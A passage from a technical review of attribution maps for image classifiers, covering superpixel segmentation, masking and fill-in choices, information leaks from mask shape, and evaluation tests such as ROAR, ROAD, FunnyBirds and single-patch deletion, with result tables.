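Small regions also need more masks when a method hides random combinations. Suppose a classifier's output is the share of the d regions that are visible, so each region is worth exactly 1/d. We hide each region with probability ½ in each of N random masks, then estimate a region's worth by subtracting the average output when it is hidden from the average when it is visible. The standard error of this difference is about 1/√(dN), which is √(d/N) times the region's true worth, so keeping the same relative precision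 requires N to grow in proportion to d.

- With 49 regions and 400 masks, each region is worth 0.020 and the standard error is 0.007.
- With 196 regions and 400 masks, each is worth 0.005 and the standard error is 0.0036.

The effect is 2.9 times its standard error with 49 regions and 1.4 times with 196. Keeping the same relative precision with four times as many regions takes four times as many masks.

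### SLIC's settings

scikit-image, a widely used Python library, sets SLIC's number of superpixels to 100 and its compactness, the weight m in the distance formula, to 10 unless the user changes them. Achanta and colleagues also used 10 as the default compactness, and gave 1 to 40 as the useful range for colours in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match the differences people see.

The compactness m in the distance formula can change which superpixel a pixel joins. For example, with superpixels spaced 32 pixels apart, a pixel of fur at the edge of the ear might be 8 pixels from the nearest centre, which is on the sleeve, and 28 pixels from the ear's centre. Its colour difference is 8 from the sleeve's centre and 2 from the ear's. If m is 10, the distances are 8.4 to the sleeve and 9.0 to the ear, so the fur joins the sleeve. If m is 1, they are 8.0 and 2.2, so the fur joins the ear. The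 best value depends on the contrast in the picture and the shapes of the objects, so the scikit-image documentation recommends trying widely spaced values, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.

A segmentation algorithm may not produce the number of superpixels requested. In scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, SLIC produced 196 superpixels on a test photograph when set to 250. Quickshift, the default algorithm in LIME's software, has no setting for the number and produced 695. Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026), in *SUPERVISE*, give an example in which two methods, both set to 350, produced 356 and 427. The second looked more accurate, partly because its superpixels were smaller. They recommend comparing segmentation methods at the number of superpixels actually produced, which is sensible for attribution maps too.

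Even good superpixels cross the outlines of objects. Achanta and colleagues measured this error by adding up, for every object that people had outlined, the full areas of the superpixels that overlapped it more than slightly. They subtracted the picture's area from the total and divided by the picture's area, so the error is zero if no superpixel crosses an outline. With about 500 superpixels, SLIC's error was 0.19, the lowest among the methods they compared. People who make attribution maps often use 50 to 200 superpixels, which are larger and will generally cross more outlines.

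### Grids, objects and trees

A square grid is easy to reproduce, but its lines cut through parts such as ears and sleeves. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares Shapley maps made with a grid, with SLIC and with segments meant to follow whole objects. Judged by eye in its example pictures, the grid fitted objects poorly, while SLIC sometimes joined unrelated things of similar colour and split single objects.

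Segment Anything (SAM) finds whole objects much better than SLIC does, but its masks can overlap, with one for a person and another for the person's shirt, and they can leave gaps. They may therefore need further processing before they can be used as regions. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) found that the automatic mode of SAM2, the second version, left large parts of pictures unsegmented and needed different settings for different images.

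Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, turn SAM's masks into regions for LIME in four steps:

1. Discard masks smaller than 500 pixels.
2. Arrange the rest in a tree, using the share of one mask that lies inside another. A shirt that lies entirely inside a person becomes a part of that person.
3. Keep the largest masks and give every leftover pixel to the nearest one.
4. Run LIME. If the user wants more detail, split the highest-scoring regions into their parts and run it again.

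Knab and colleagues report better results than with conventional segmentation on several tests of ImageNet classifiers. They acknowledge that the third step makes the regions less distinct. If SAM finds the dog but not the lawn, the grass around the dog may become part of the dog's region, in which case LIME can't separate the dog from its background.

*SAM 3* (2025) describes a version of SAM that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object. This makes it much easier to hide one kind of object across a set of pictures, such as every hand in 1,000 photographs of dogs, but the user must already suspect that the classifier relies on hands.

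Another approach is to let the results guide the division. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, object that LIME can't repair a bad segmentation once it has started. Their method first builds a tree from the bottom up, repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

where each quantity describes the merged region. It then works down from the whole picture, estimating Shapley values and splitting whichever region has the highest total. A plain lawn can remain one large region while the dog's face breaks up into small ones.

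In seven experiments on different models and tasks, this tree generally did better than one that cut the picture into rectangles. However, two of the four scores measured overlap with outlines people had drawn around objects, and a map can match an outline even if the classifier does not rely on the object. In one experiment, the "classifier" was a formula that returned the visible share of the object's pixels, so the right answer was known, but this setup suits regions shaped like objects.

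### More than 300 combinations

The most systematic evidence comes from *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, in which Pihlgren and Främling split removal methods into their components and recombined them. They tested over 300 pipelines on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, with three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). The experiment required nearly a billion runs of the networks. They scored each map by SRG, the gap between the two deletion curves, given here in per cent.

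The regions were either a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels. In both cases the masks had soft edges, so a hidden region faded from the fill-in colour at its centre to the original picture around it. This also allowed a separate score for each pixel p:

w_p = Σ_s w_s · M_s(p) / Σ_s M_s(p)

Here w_s is the score of region s, and M_s(p) is how strongly that region's mask hides pixel p. A pixel near the border between an ear with a score of 0.3 and a sleeve with a score of 0.1 gets 0.22 if the ear's mask hides it by 0.6 and the sleeve's by 0.4.

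The table gives the average SRG for four formulas that turn the network's outputs into scores, all with the same smoothing. SHAP is a weighted regression that estimates Shapley values. PDA is prediction difference analysis, simplified here to a comparison of average outputs.

| Regions | One score per | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
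| Grid | Pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC | Region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per region, SLIC beat the grid by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the formula changed the result by at most 1.2 points. Scoring single pixels helped the grid more than it helped SLIC. With RISE, the grid with pixel scores reached 17.8, almost the same as SLIC with one score per region, so blending scores across borders offsets much of the harm from badly placed borders.

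The choice of masks had a larger effect than any of this. Hiding one region at a time (leave-one-out) gave an SRG of 13.3 with every formula, and showing one at a time gave 14.9. With 400 random masks, the four formulas scored between 22.3 and 24.1. With 4,000 random masks for AlexNet and VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, they scored between 24.0 and 25.8. Switching from leave-one-out to random masks should therefore improve the score far more than switching from a grid to SLIC.

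More masks did not always help, though. Pihlgren and Främling also tried a scheme similar to the usual one for SHAP, which starts with nearly complete and nearly empty pictures. Even with thousands of masks, it scored no higher than 18.8.

The formula did matter when there were few masks. With 50 random masks, RISE and PDA scored 16.0, but LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8. LIME and SHAP fit a linear model, which has 50 unknowns for 49 regions, including the constant, so 50 masks leave no spare data to average out errors.

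Pihlgren and Främling compared removal methods only with one another, so we can't tell from their results whether removal does better than gradients. They aimed for 49 regions throughout and tested no vision transformers. They also used similar fill-ins for their masks and their test: the average colour of ImageNet for the masks, and the average colour of each picture for the test. In the experiments by Blücher and colleagues, the fill-in had a larger effect than the number or shape of the superpixels.

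### Evidence smaller than a superpixel

Segmentation can matter much more for pictures unlike ordinary photographs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into 16 types, such as invoices and letters. They compared superpixels with grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. "Agreement" in the table is the average rank correlation between runs on the same page with different random masks. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

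| Regions | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, one region for the rest | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, 30 by 10 grid for the rest | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement fell as the grid around the boxes became finer, as we would expect if more regions need more masks. But maps that agree more are not necessarily more faithful. The coarse grid gave the most repeatable maps, while the text boxes did better on both other tests.

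The fifth row shows that, with large regions, a good linear fit doesn't guarantee a useful map. LIME's linear model fitted the network's outputs better with this division than with any other, but its ranking of the regions was worse than a random one would be. When Telnoff and colleagues hid the regions ranked most important first, the network's output stayed higher on average (0.359) than when they hid the least important first (0.179).

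Many pages in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier studies found that obscuring the codes greatly reduces networks' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand. When the regions were text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. When the regions came from SLIC, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC tends to merge the small code with the paper around it.

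The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because it starts from pages where the boxes had already found the code. A rank of 39 among many superpixels also can't be compared directly with a rank among fewer boxes. Even so, someone who checked those pages with SLIC alone would probably have missed the network's reliance on the code in most of them.

LIME's answer can depend heavily on how the regions are tuned. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues trained a network to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's top region with the area people had marked as relevant. The overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.52 with Quickshift's default settings, 0.89 with tuned Quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. They had tuned the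 settings to maximise this overlap, so the high figures partly show that the regions can be adjusted until LIME highlights what people expect.

### The outline of a hidden region

Superpixels that follow an object closely have a drawback of their own. When someone paints over them, the object's silhouette stays in the picture.

This probably explains why hiding the top superpixels did less damage than hiding random regions of equal area in *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*. The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis and does not test it separately.

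*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tests the effect of shape more directly. It compares masks shaped like the object with broken-up masks whose shape should reveal little about the class. It also compares black and grey paint with layer masking, which applies the mask inside the network as well as to the pixels. Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with object-shaped masks but the highest with broken-up ones. It therefore disturbed the network less in general, and the higher accuracy when objects were painted over must have come largely from their shape. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, painting over the object lowered accuracy much less than layer masking did.

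*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) expresses the leak in terms of information. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after masking. Then

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the total information the masked picture gives about the class. The first term on the right is the information from the visible content, which is what we want to measure. The second is the information from the mask alone, and the third is a correction for overlap. If the mask can be recovered exactly from the picture, as with a conspicuous grey patch, the correction is zero and the result includes all of I(C; M).

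In an extreme case, an attribution method might always select the top left corner of beagle pictures and the top right corner of cat pictures. A network trained on the masked pictures could then identify every animal by the position of the grey patch, even if the visible pixels contained no useful information. A network trained only on ordinary photographs has not learned this link, but it may well recognise an animal if the grey patch forms its silhouette.

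Widening the mask by a few pixels or softening its edges blurs the object's outline. Masking a rectangle around the object removes the outline altogether, but it also hides some of the surroundings, and the network may associate rectangles with classes such as "crate". These precautions matter more for masks from Segment Anything, which follow whole objects closely, than for squares.

### Filling a region with its own average colour

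Superpixels can also fail because the fill-in preserves too much of the image. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent. Painting every superpixel except one black reduced the probability to 9 per cent. Filling the same superpixels each with its own average colour reduced it only to 77 per cent.

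A standard identity in statistics explains why. Let x_i be the brightness of pixel i, m_s the average brightness of region s, n_s its number of pixels and x̄ the average of the picture. Then

Σ_i (x_i − x̄)² = Σ_s Σ_(i in s) (x_i − m_s)² + Σ_s n_s (m_s − x̄)²

The left side is the total variation in the picture. The first term on the right is the variation inside regions, and the second is the variation between them. Filling every region with its own average removes only the variation inside regions.

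Four pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 have a total variation of 0.50, measured as the sum of squared differences from their mean. If one region contains the two dark pixels and another the two bright ones, the variation inside the regions is 0.01, so filling each region with its average keeps 98 per cent of the total. If one region contains the darkest and brightest pixels and the other contains the middle two, both averages are 0.5 and no variation is left. SLIC groups pixels of similar colour, and this fill-in removes the least variation when regions are grouped that way.

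In a larger experiment, Sokol and Flach divided 100 ImageNet pictures into 5 to 40 SLIC superpixels, hid random sets of them, and measured the change in the probability of the original class. Average colours changed it less than any other fill-in, and the gap widened as the number of superpixels grew. Black, white, four other fixed colours and a random colour for each superpixel all had similar effects. Someone who moves to smaller superpixels while using average colours will therefore see smaller drops, partly because each region contains less evidence and partly because average colours have less effect relative to the other fill-ins.

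### Checking a map against other segmentations

Rerunning a method with new random masks tests only part of a map's stability. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1, across ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images. All ten runs on an image used the same superpixels, so the figure reflects only the randomness of the masks. *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that adding slight noise to an image can alter the automatic segmentation, and with it the map. Anyone testing how a map responds to noise should therefore also try keeping the original segmentation, to separate a change in the regions from a change in the classifier's behaviour.

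A reasonable check would divide the image into about 50, 100 and 200 SLIC superpixels, each at two levels of compactness, and into a square grid in two positions. Since the regions differ each time, their scores can't be compared one by one. The experimenter can instead outline the ear once by hand and record the share of the image's pixels that score below the ear's average.

Suppose the eight results are 96, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 88 and 61 per cent. The median is 91.5, but the range from 61 to 96 should be reported with it, along with the number of regions each segmentation produced. The 61 may come from a segmentation that merged the ear with the sleeve. Hiding the hand-drawn ear and the sleeve separately would show whether the merger caused the low figure.

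Comparing the ear with random regions of equal area can also mislead, because smooth blobs and jagged superpixels can disturb a network differently. Moving the ear's mask to other places in the picture keeps both the area and the shape the same. If 20 moved copies lower the beagle score by 0.2 on average and never by more than 0.5, a drop of 0.9 for the ear is unlikely to come from the grey patch alone. The moved copies don't control for the ear's outline, since only the original mask lines up with the dog's head. Repeating the test with a wider, softer mask shows whether that outline was still helping the classifier.

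## Which method is more accurate when tested?

Moving a mask or redrawing the regions shows how stable a map is. These checks don't show whether a gradient map or an occlusion map describes the classifier better, because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Most researchers instead use deletion curves, which test a map by removing parts of the image. This makes the comparison partly circular, since the test favours methods that measure the effect of removal, as occlusion does.

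Picard and colleagues work out which ranking of regions scores best on the deletion test when the model is linear. The area under the deletion curve adds up the scores after each step, so hiding a region early lowers every later score, and a smaller area is better. Suppose three regions contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a score of 6. Hiding the largest contribution first leaves scores of 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 4. The reverse order leaves 5, 3 and 0, which add up to 8. The best order ranks regions by how much the score drops when each is hidden alone, and leave-one-out measures exactly those drops if it uses the same fill-in as the test. The same order also scores best on the insertion test, so the two tests aren't independent checks for a linear model.

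Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, object to including gradients in this comparison. A gradient measures sensitivity, and it can do that well while poorly predicting the effect of removing pixels. Their own deletion test on ImageNet also gave an absurd result: masking pixels in random order lowered a VGG-16's accuracy faster than masking them in the order given by Grad-CAM. This is probably because scattered holes disturb a trained network more than the connected holes left by following Grad-CAM's order.

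An evaluator could test a map without removing parts of the image by checking whether its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Wang and Wang tried this with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose workings can be read from its weights. At first the highest-scoring pixel was inside the box around the digit in every picture. They then changed the weight of the top left corner pixel by the same amount for every class. All the class scores rose equally, so the predicted labels and the accuracy of 79.51 per cent stayed the same, but the highest-scoring pixel was now always in the corner. The map therefore failed the test on every picture, although it described the scores correctly both before and after the change.

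### Retraining on the altered pictures

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate lost information from the strangeness of the altered pictures. The procedure is:

1. Train a ResNet-50 and make an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour.
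3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and average their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

Lower accuracy means the method was better at finding the pixels that carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of map on ImageNet and on sets of food and bird photographs, which required 540 altered datasets.

They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless inputs were removed, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. Accuracy held steady with retraining until all 12 had been removed.

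The effect on photographs was even larger. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information about the label had survived, so the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered to it. But retraining also lets a network learn to use the remaining pixels in ways the original never did, besides getting it used to the replaced ones.

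The table shows ImageNet accuracy after retraining with a tenth of the pixels left. The middle column shows results from the ROAR test, where lower is better. The last column shows results from a companion test that keeps the highest-scoring pixels, so higher is better.

| Ranking | Lowest-scoring tenth left | Highest-scoring tenth left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 |
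| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

In the ROAR test, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. The result was the same for the food and bird photographs at this level of removal. Guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when 10 per cent of the pixels were removed, but not when more were removed.

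SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, so it equals SmoothGrad-Squared wherever the average gradient is zero. Squaring a single map without using noisy copies barely beat random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels. This may explain part of their success, and part of the success of SWAG's pooled maps when Hartley and colleagues retrained their networks.

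Like other retraining tests, ROAR can miss evidence that appears in more than one part of an image. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

### Pixels with negative scores

Both columns of the table show an odd result for integrated gradients. The highest-scoring tenth of the pixels was more useful to a new network than a random tenth, as expected, but so was the lowest-scoring tenth. Cai and colleagues (2026) explain that the lowest scores in a signed map are strongly negative rather than close to zero, and belong to pixels that the network used as evidence for another class.

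Suppose long ears are visible in 30 pictures of beagles and 70 pictures of bassets, and the network treats them as evidence for "basset". ROAR hides the ears in the basset pictures, where they score highly, and leaves them in the beagle pictures, where their scores are negative. The share of pictures with visible long ears that show beagles rises from 30 to 100 per cent, so a new network can use the ears to recognise beagles. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor ROAR result even if every score in it was correct.

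Cai and colleagues prove that the mutual information between such a feature and the label rises. Their proof uses an approximation and assumes that the test hides the feature in every picture of one class and in none of the other, so it explains how the leak arises but not how large it is in practice.

Pixels on the object itself can also get negative scores if the map explains the probability. In the earlier example, the scores were 6 for "beagle", 5 for "basset" and 3 for "sweatshirt", and the beagle's probability was 0.71. Suppose hiding an ear lowers the beagle score by 0.5 and the basset score by 2. The probability of "beagle" then rises to 0.86. The ear therefore counts against the beagle's probability although it raises the beagle's score, and ROAR would leave it in the picture. In general, a feature lowers the probability of class y when

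exp(ξ_y) < Σ_k q_k · exp(ξ_k)

where ξ_k is how much the feature adds to the score of class k, and the sum runs over the other classes. Each counts in proportion to q_k, its share of the probability that the other classes have when the feature is absent.

This also makes ROAR's comparison between methods uneven. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, so their lowest-scoring pixels are mostly irrelevant ones. Cai and colleagues conclude that the large gap between these two methods and the rest is partly due to the missing signs.

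They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead. Hooker and colleagues had tried this and called it a poor way to tell methods apart because the results were close together. Their ImageNet results were close, apart from VarGrad's, but their results for bird photographs were not. Keeping a tenth of the pixels in those photographs gave 37.24 per cent for the random ranking and 62.64 per cent for integrated gradients.

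Cai and colleagues tested both versions on small datasets of images. The table shows accuracy on two of them after full retraining, again with a tenth of the pixels left.

| Ranking | CIFAR10, lowest left | CIFAR10, highest left | STL10, lowest left | STL10, highest left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Plain gradient | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
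| Integrated gradients | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

All three methods looked worse than random when the lowest-scoring pixels remained, as Hooker and colleagues had also found. When the highest-scoring pixels remained instead, integrated gradients ranked first on both collections and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Cai and colleagues suggest comparing the two versions, since the pixels a method scores highest should be more useful than those it scores lowest. Integrated gradients passes this check on all three collections. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad fail it on CIFAR10 and STL10, though the differences are small. These failures are unsurprising because the sign of a plain gradient means little in a photograph.

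### Fine-tuning only the last layer

A fully retrained network may have little in common with the one being explained. Cai and colleagues therefore also tried retraining only the last layer, using a tenth of the training pictures and leaving the layers that extract features as they were. They did this once while keeping the highest-scoring pixels and once while removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. A good method keeps accuracy high in the first case and lowers it quickly in the second, so they measured the area between the two accuracy curves. These are the results on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer:

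| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over many baselines | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated gradients with noise along the path | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues suspected cancellation or saturation in the Swin transformer. When only the tenth of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients was left, the network's accuracy was 9.9 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for a random tenth and 42.9 per cent for the top tenth chosen by the version with noise along the path. Good results on a ResNet would therefore have been a poor reason to choose integrated gradients for the transformer.

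These tests involve circular reasoning too. One reason Cai and colleagues give for keeping the highest-scoring pixels is that integrated gradients then ranks first, as they expected from theory. But if we trust a test because it agrees with a theory, its results can't be strong evidence for that theory. The fill-in for removed pixels was also the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which probably gave that method an advantage over the plain gradient.

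Neither Hooker and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tested an occlusion method, so their results can't show whether occlusion or gradient saliency is more accurate. Retraining tests need maps for many training images, and Cai and colleagues chose gradient methods partly because they are efficient.

### Hiding the shape of the holes

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the holes, which is the leak that *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the masked picture, the size of the leak is

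I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′) = I(x′; M) − I(x′; M | C)

The terms on the right measure how much information the masked picture contains about where the holes are. If it contains almost none, both terms and the leak are close to zero.

The paper proposes a test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), that tries to achieve this with a better fill-in. It estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds some noise, so that the filled areas have no conspicuous edges. With the usual fill-in, the ranking of integrated gradients and its two SmoothGrad variants changed depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first, but with ROAD it was consistent. Retraining made little difference to ROAD's results, so an evaluator could skip it and cut computation by up to 99 per cent.

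Hiding the holes should matter even more when comparing the two families, since patches and scattered pixels leave holes of very different shapes. But Cai and colleagues object that changing the fill-in also changes what the test measures. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline explains how the classifier's output differs between the photograph and a black image. If the test replaces pixels with a blend of their neighbours, it measures the effect of a different change, so a method can score lower even if it correctly explains the change it was set up to explain.

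### Birds with removable parts

Computer graphics can remove part of an object without leaving a gap to fill. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth designed 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Their software can draw a bird without its beak, showing the background where the beak would have been. In half of the training pictures, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, so a bird without a beak resembles pictures the network was trained on. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training treats all of those species as correct.

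The correctness test removes each part in turn and ranks the parts by how much the class score falls. It then ranks the parts by the sum of the attribution map's values inside each one and compares the two rankings. The result is ½ + ½ · r, where r is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.

Another test depends less on removal. Because Hesse and colleagues designed the species, they know which sets of parts are enough to identify each one. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must use at least one of these sets, so they measure how much of such a set the map marks as important. The table shows some *FunnyBirds* (2023) scores for three networks. RISE and LIME are the removal methods.

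| Method | Correctness: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT | Sufficient parts: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LIME | – | – | – | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

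LIME has no correctness score because Hesse and colleagues used a version that marks each pixel only as important or unimportant.

RISE predicted the effect of removing single parts better than integrated gradients did on the VGG-16 and the vision transformer, and slightly worse on the ResNet-50. On the transformer, RISE's score of 0.79 corresponds to a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.30 for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients was better than RISE at finding a sufficient set of parts on all three networks, and LIME was better than both on two of them.

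Hesse and colleagues also measured how many unimportant parts and background objects each map left unmarked, because a map that marked the whole bird would include every sufficient set. Integrated gradients scored 0.97, 0.81 and 0.90 on the three networks, LIME scored 0.92, 0.78 and 0.85, and RISE scored 0.84, 0.63 and 0.83. RISE may have scored lowest because its masks are coarse and the parts are fairly small.

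Integrated gradients had the best average over all the tests among general-purpose methods, but this doesn't show that gradient methods are more accurate in general. Gradient times input scored close to chance on correctness, and LIME's average includes zeros for tests where it could not be used. The bird images are also much simpler than photographs. Each bird has only five parts, and the network learns from training on incomplete birds that any part can be missing.

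### Hiding one patch of a photograph

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, bring the same approach to ImageNet. They divide every picture into the same 16 square patches, hide each patch in turn and record the drop in the class score. Their in-domain single-deletion score is

(1/N) · Σ_n r(attribution sums of the 16 patches, score drops of the 16 patches)

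for N pictures, with r the rank correlation within picture n. Zero means no relationship.

Before the test, the network is fine-tuned on ordinary pictures and on pictures with one random patch hidden, in the same proportions as in the test. The patches come from the same grid in every picture, so the position of the hidden patch can't reveal the class. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each one.

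Fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on complete pictures only slightly, from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent. With the most damaging patch of each picture hidden, accuracy rose from 41.94 to 53.97 per cent, which suggests that some of the original drop in accuracy occurred because the network was not used to hidden patches. Fine-tuning changed the network's probability for the correct class by 0.049 on average, whereas the probabilities from a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 differed by 0.133 on average.

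The table compares this score with scores from the same test on the original network and from an ordinary deletion test, which hides more and more of the picture. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | One patch, fine-tuned | One patch, original | Many patches, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
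| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |

RISE scored almost three times as high as integrated gradients when the test hid many patches, but lower when the test hid only one. RISE builds its maps from half-covered images, which resemble those in the middle of a deletion test, so it has an advantage at that stage. SmoothGrad-Squared, which did very well in ROAR, also scored well only when much of the image was removed. In the fine-tuned test, it scored lower than plain integrated gradients, which uses no squaring or added noise.

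Hesse and colleagues found another reason for the reversal. A deletion test normally computes one map from the complete picture and uses it for every removal. When they computed a new map after each removal, integrated gradients and gradient times input became the best methods in the test. These methods had done poorly before partly because a map of the complete picture is of little use once most of the patches are missing.

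This test includes a removal method, but it isn't a neutral measure of removal, because the score drops it treats as correct are leave-one-out scores. A leave-one-out map made with the same patches, fill-in and network would score a perfect 1 by definition. The test does show which other methods best predict leave-one-out scores, but like leave-one-out, it misses duplicated evidence. In the photograph of two beagles, a map that credits both dogs would score lower for doing so. Hesse and colleagues accept that scoring patches one at a time is a simplification, and argue that any readable explanation has to simplify the network somehow.

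Fine-tuning does seem to keep the choice of fill-in from changing the rankings much. In other tests, changing the fill-in reversed rankings when the network had not been fine-tuned. But when Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random noise or a blur instead of a plain colour, the rankings of the methods had correlations of 0.96 or more with the plain-colour ranking. The number of patches also made little difference to the rankings, although with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to separate them well.

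The choice of network affected scores more than the choice between many of the methods. Scores were higher on a VGG-16 than on a ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer than on either. They also fell as ResNets became deeper. BagNet, Brendel and Bethge's patch-averaging network, had by far the highest score, 0.797, but its accuracy after fine-tuning was 68.37 per cent, more than eight points below the ResNet-50's.

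These tests don't show that either family is more accurate in general. A good gradient method often beats a coarse removal method at predicting the effect of small removals, while RISE does better when much of the picture is removed. The 2026 comparison on detectors of AI-generated pictures also had mixed results. The plain gradient, used alone, performs worst in most of these comparisons, so good results for integrated gradients or Grad-CAM aren't evidence that it is accurate.

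### Choosing settings that favour a method

Evaluators can often make the method they prefer win by choosing the test's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) demonstrates this with three methods: the plain gradient, LRP and KernelSHAP (a removal method that estimates Shapley values). The paper uses an ordinary deletion test and only settings that are common in published work. It tests 18 combinations, using three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three fill-ins (two kinds of noise and a blur), and maps with and without normalisation.

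On handwritten digits, with uniform noise as the fill-in, the plain gradient scored best at 20.23 (lower is better), followed by KernelSHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19. With a blur as the fill-in, LRP scored best at 19.31, followed by the gradient at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave a chosen method the largest advantage over the other two. On small chest X-rays they could make any of the three win:

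| Settings chosen to favour | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 19.61 | 19.99 | 25.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 19.95 | 19.55 | 26.42 |
| LRP | 47.42 | 45.30 | 43.53 |

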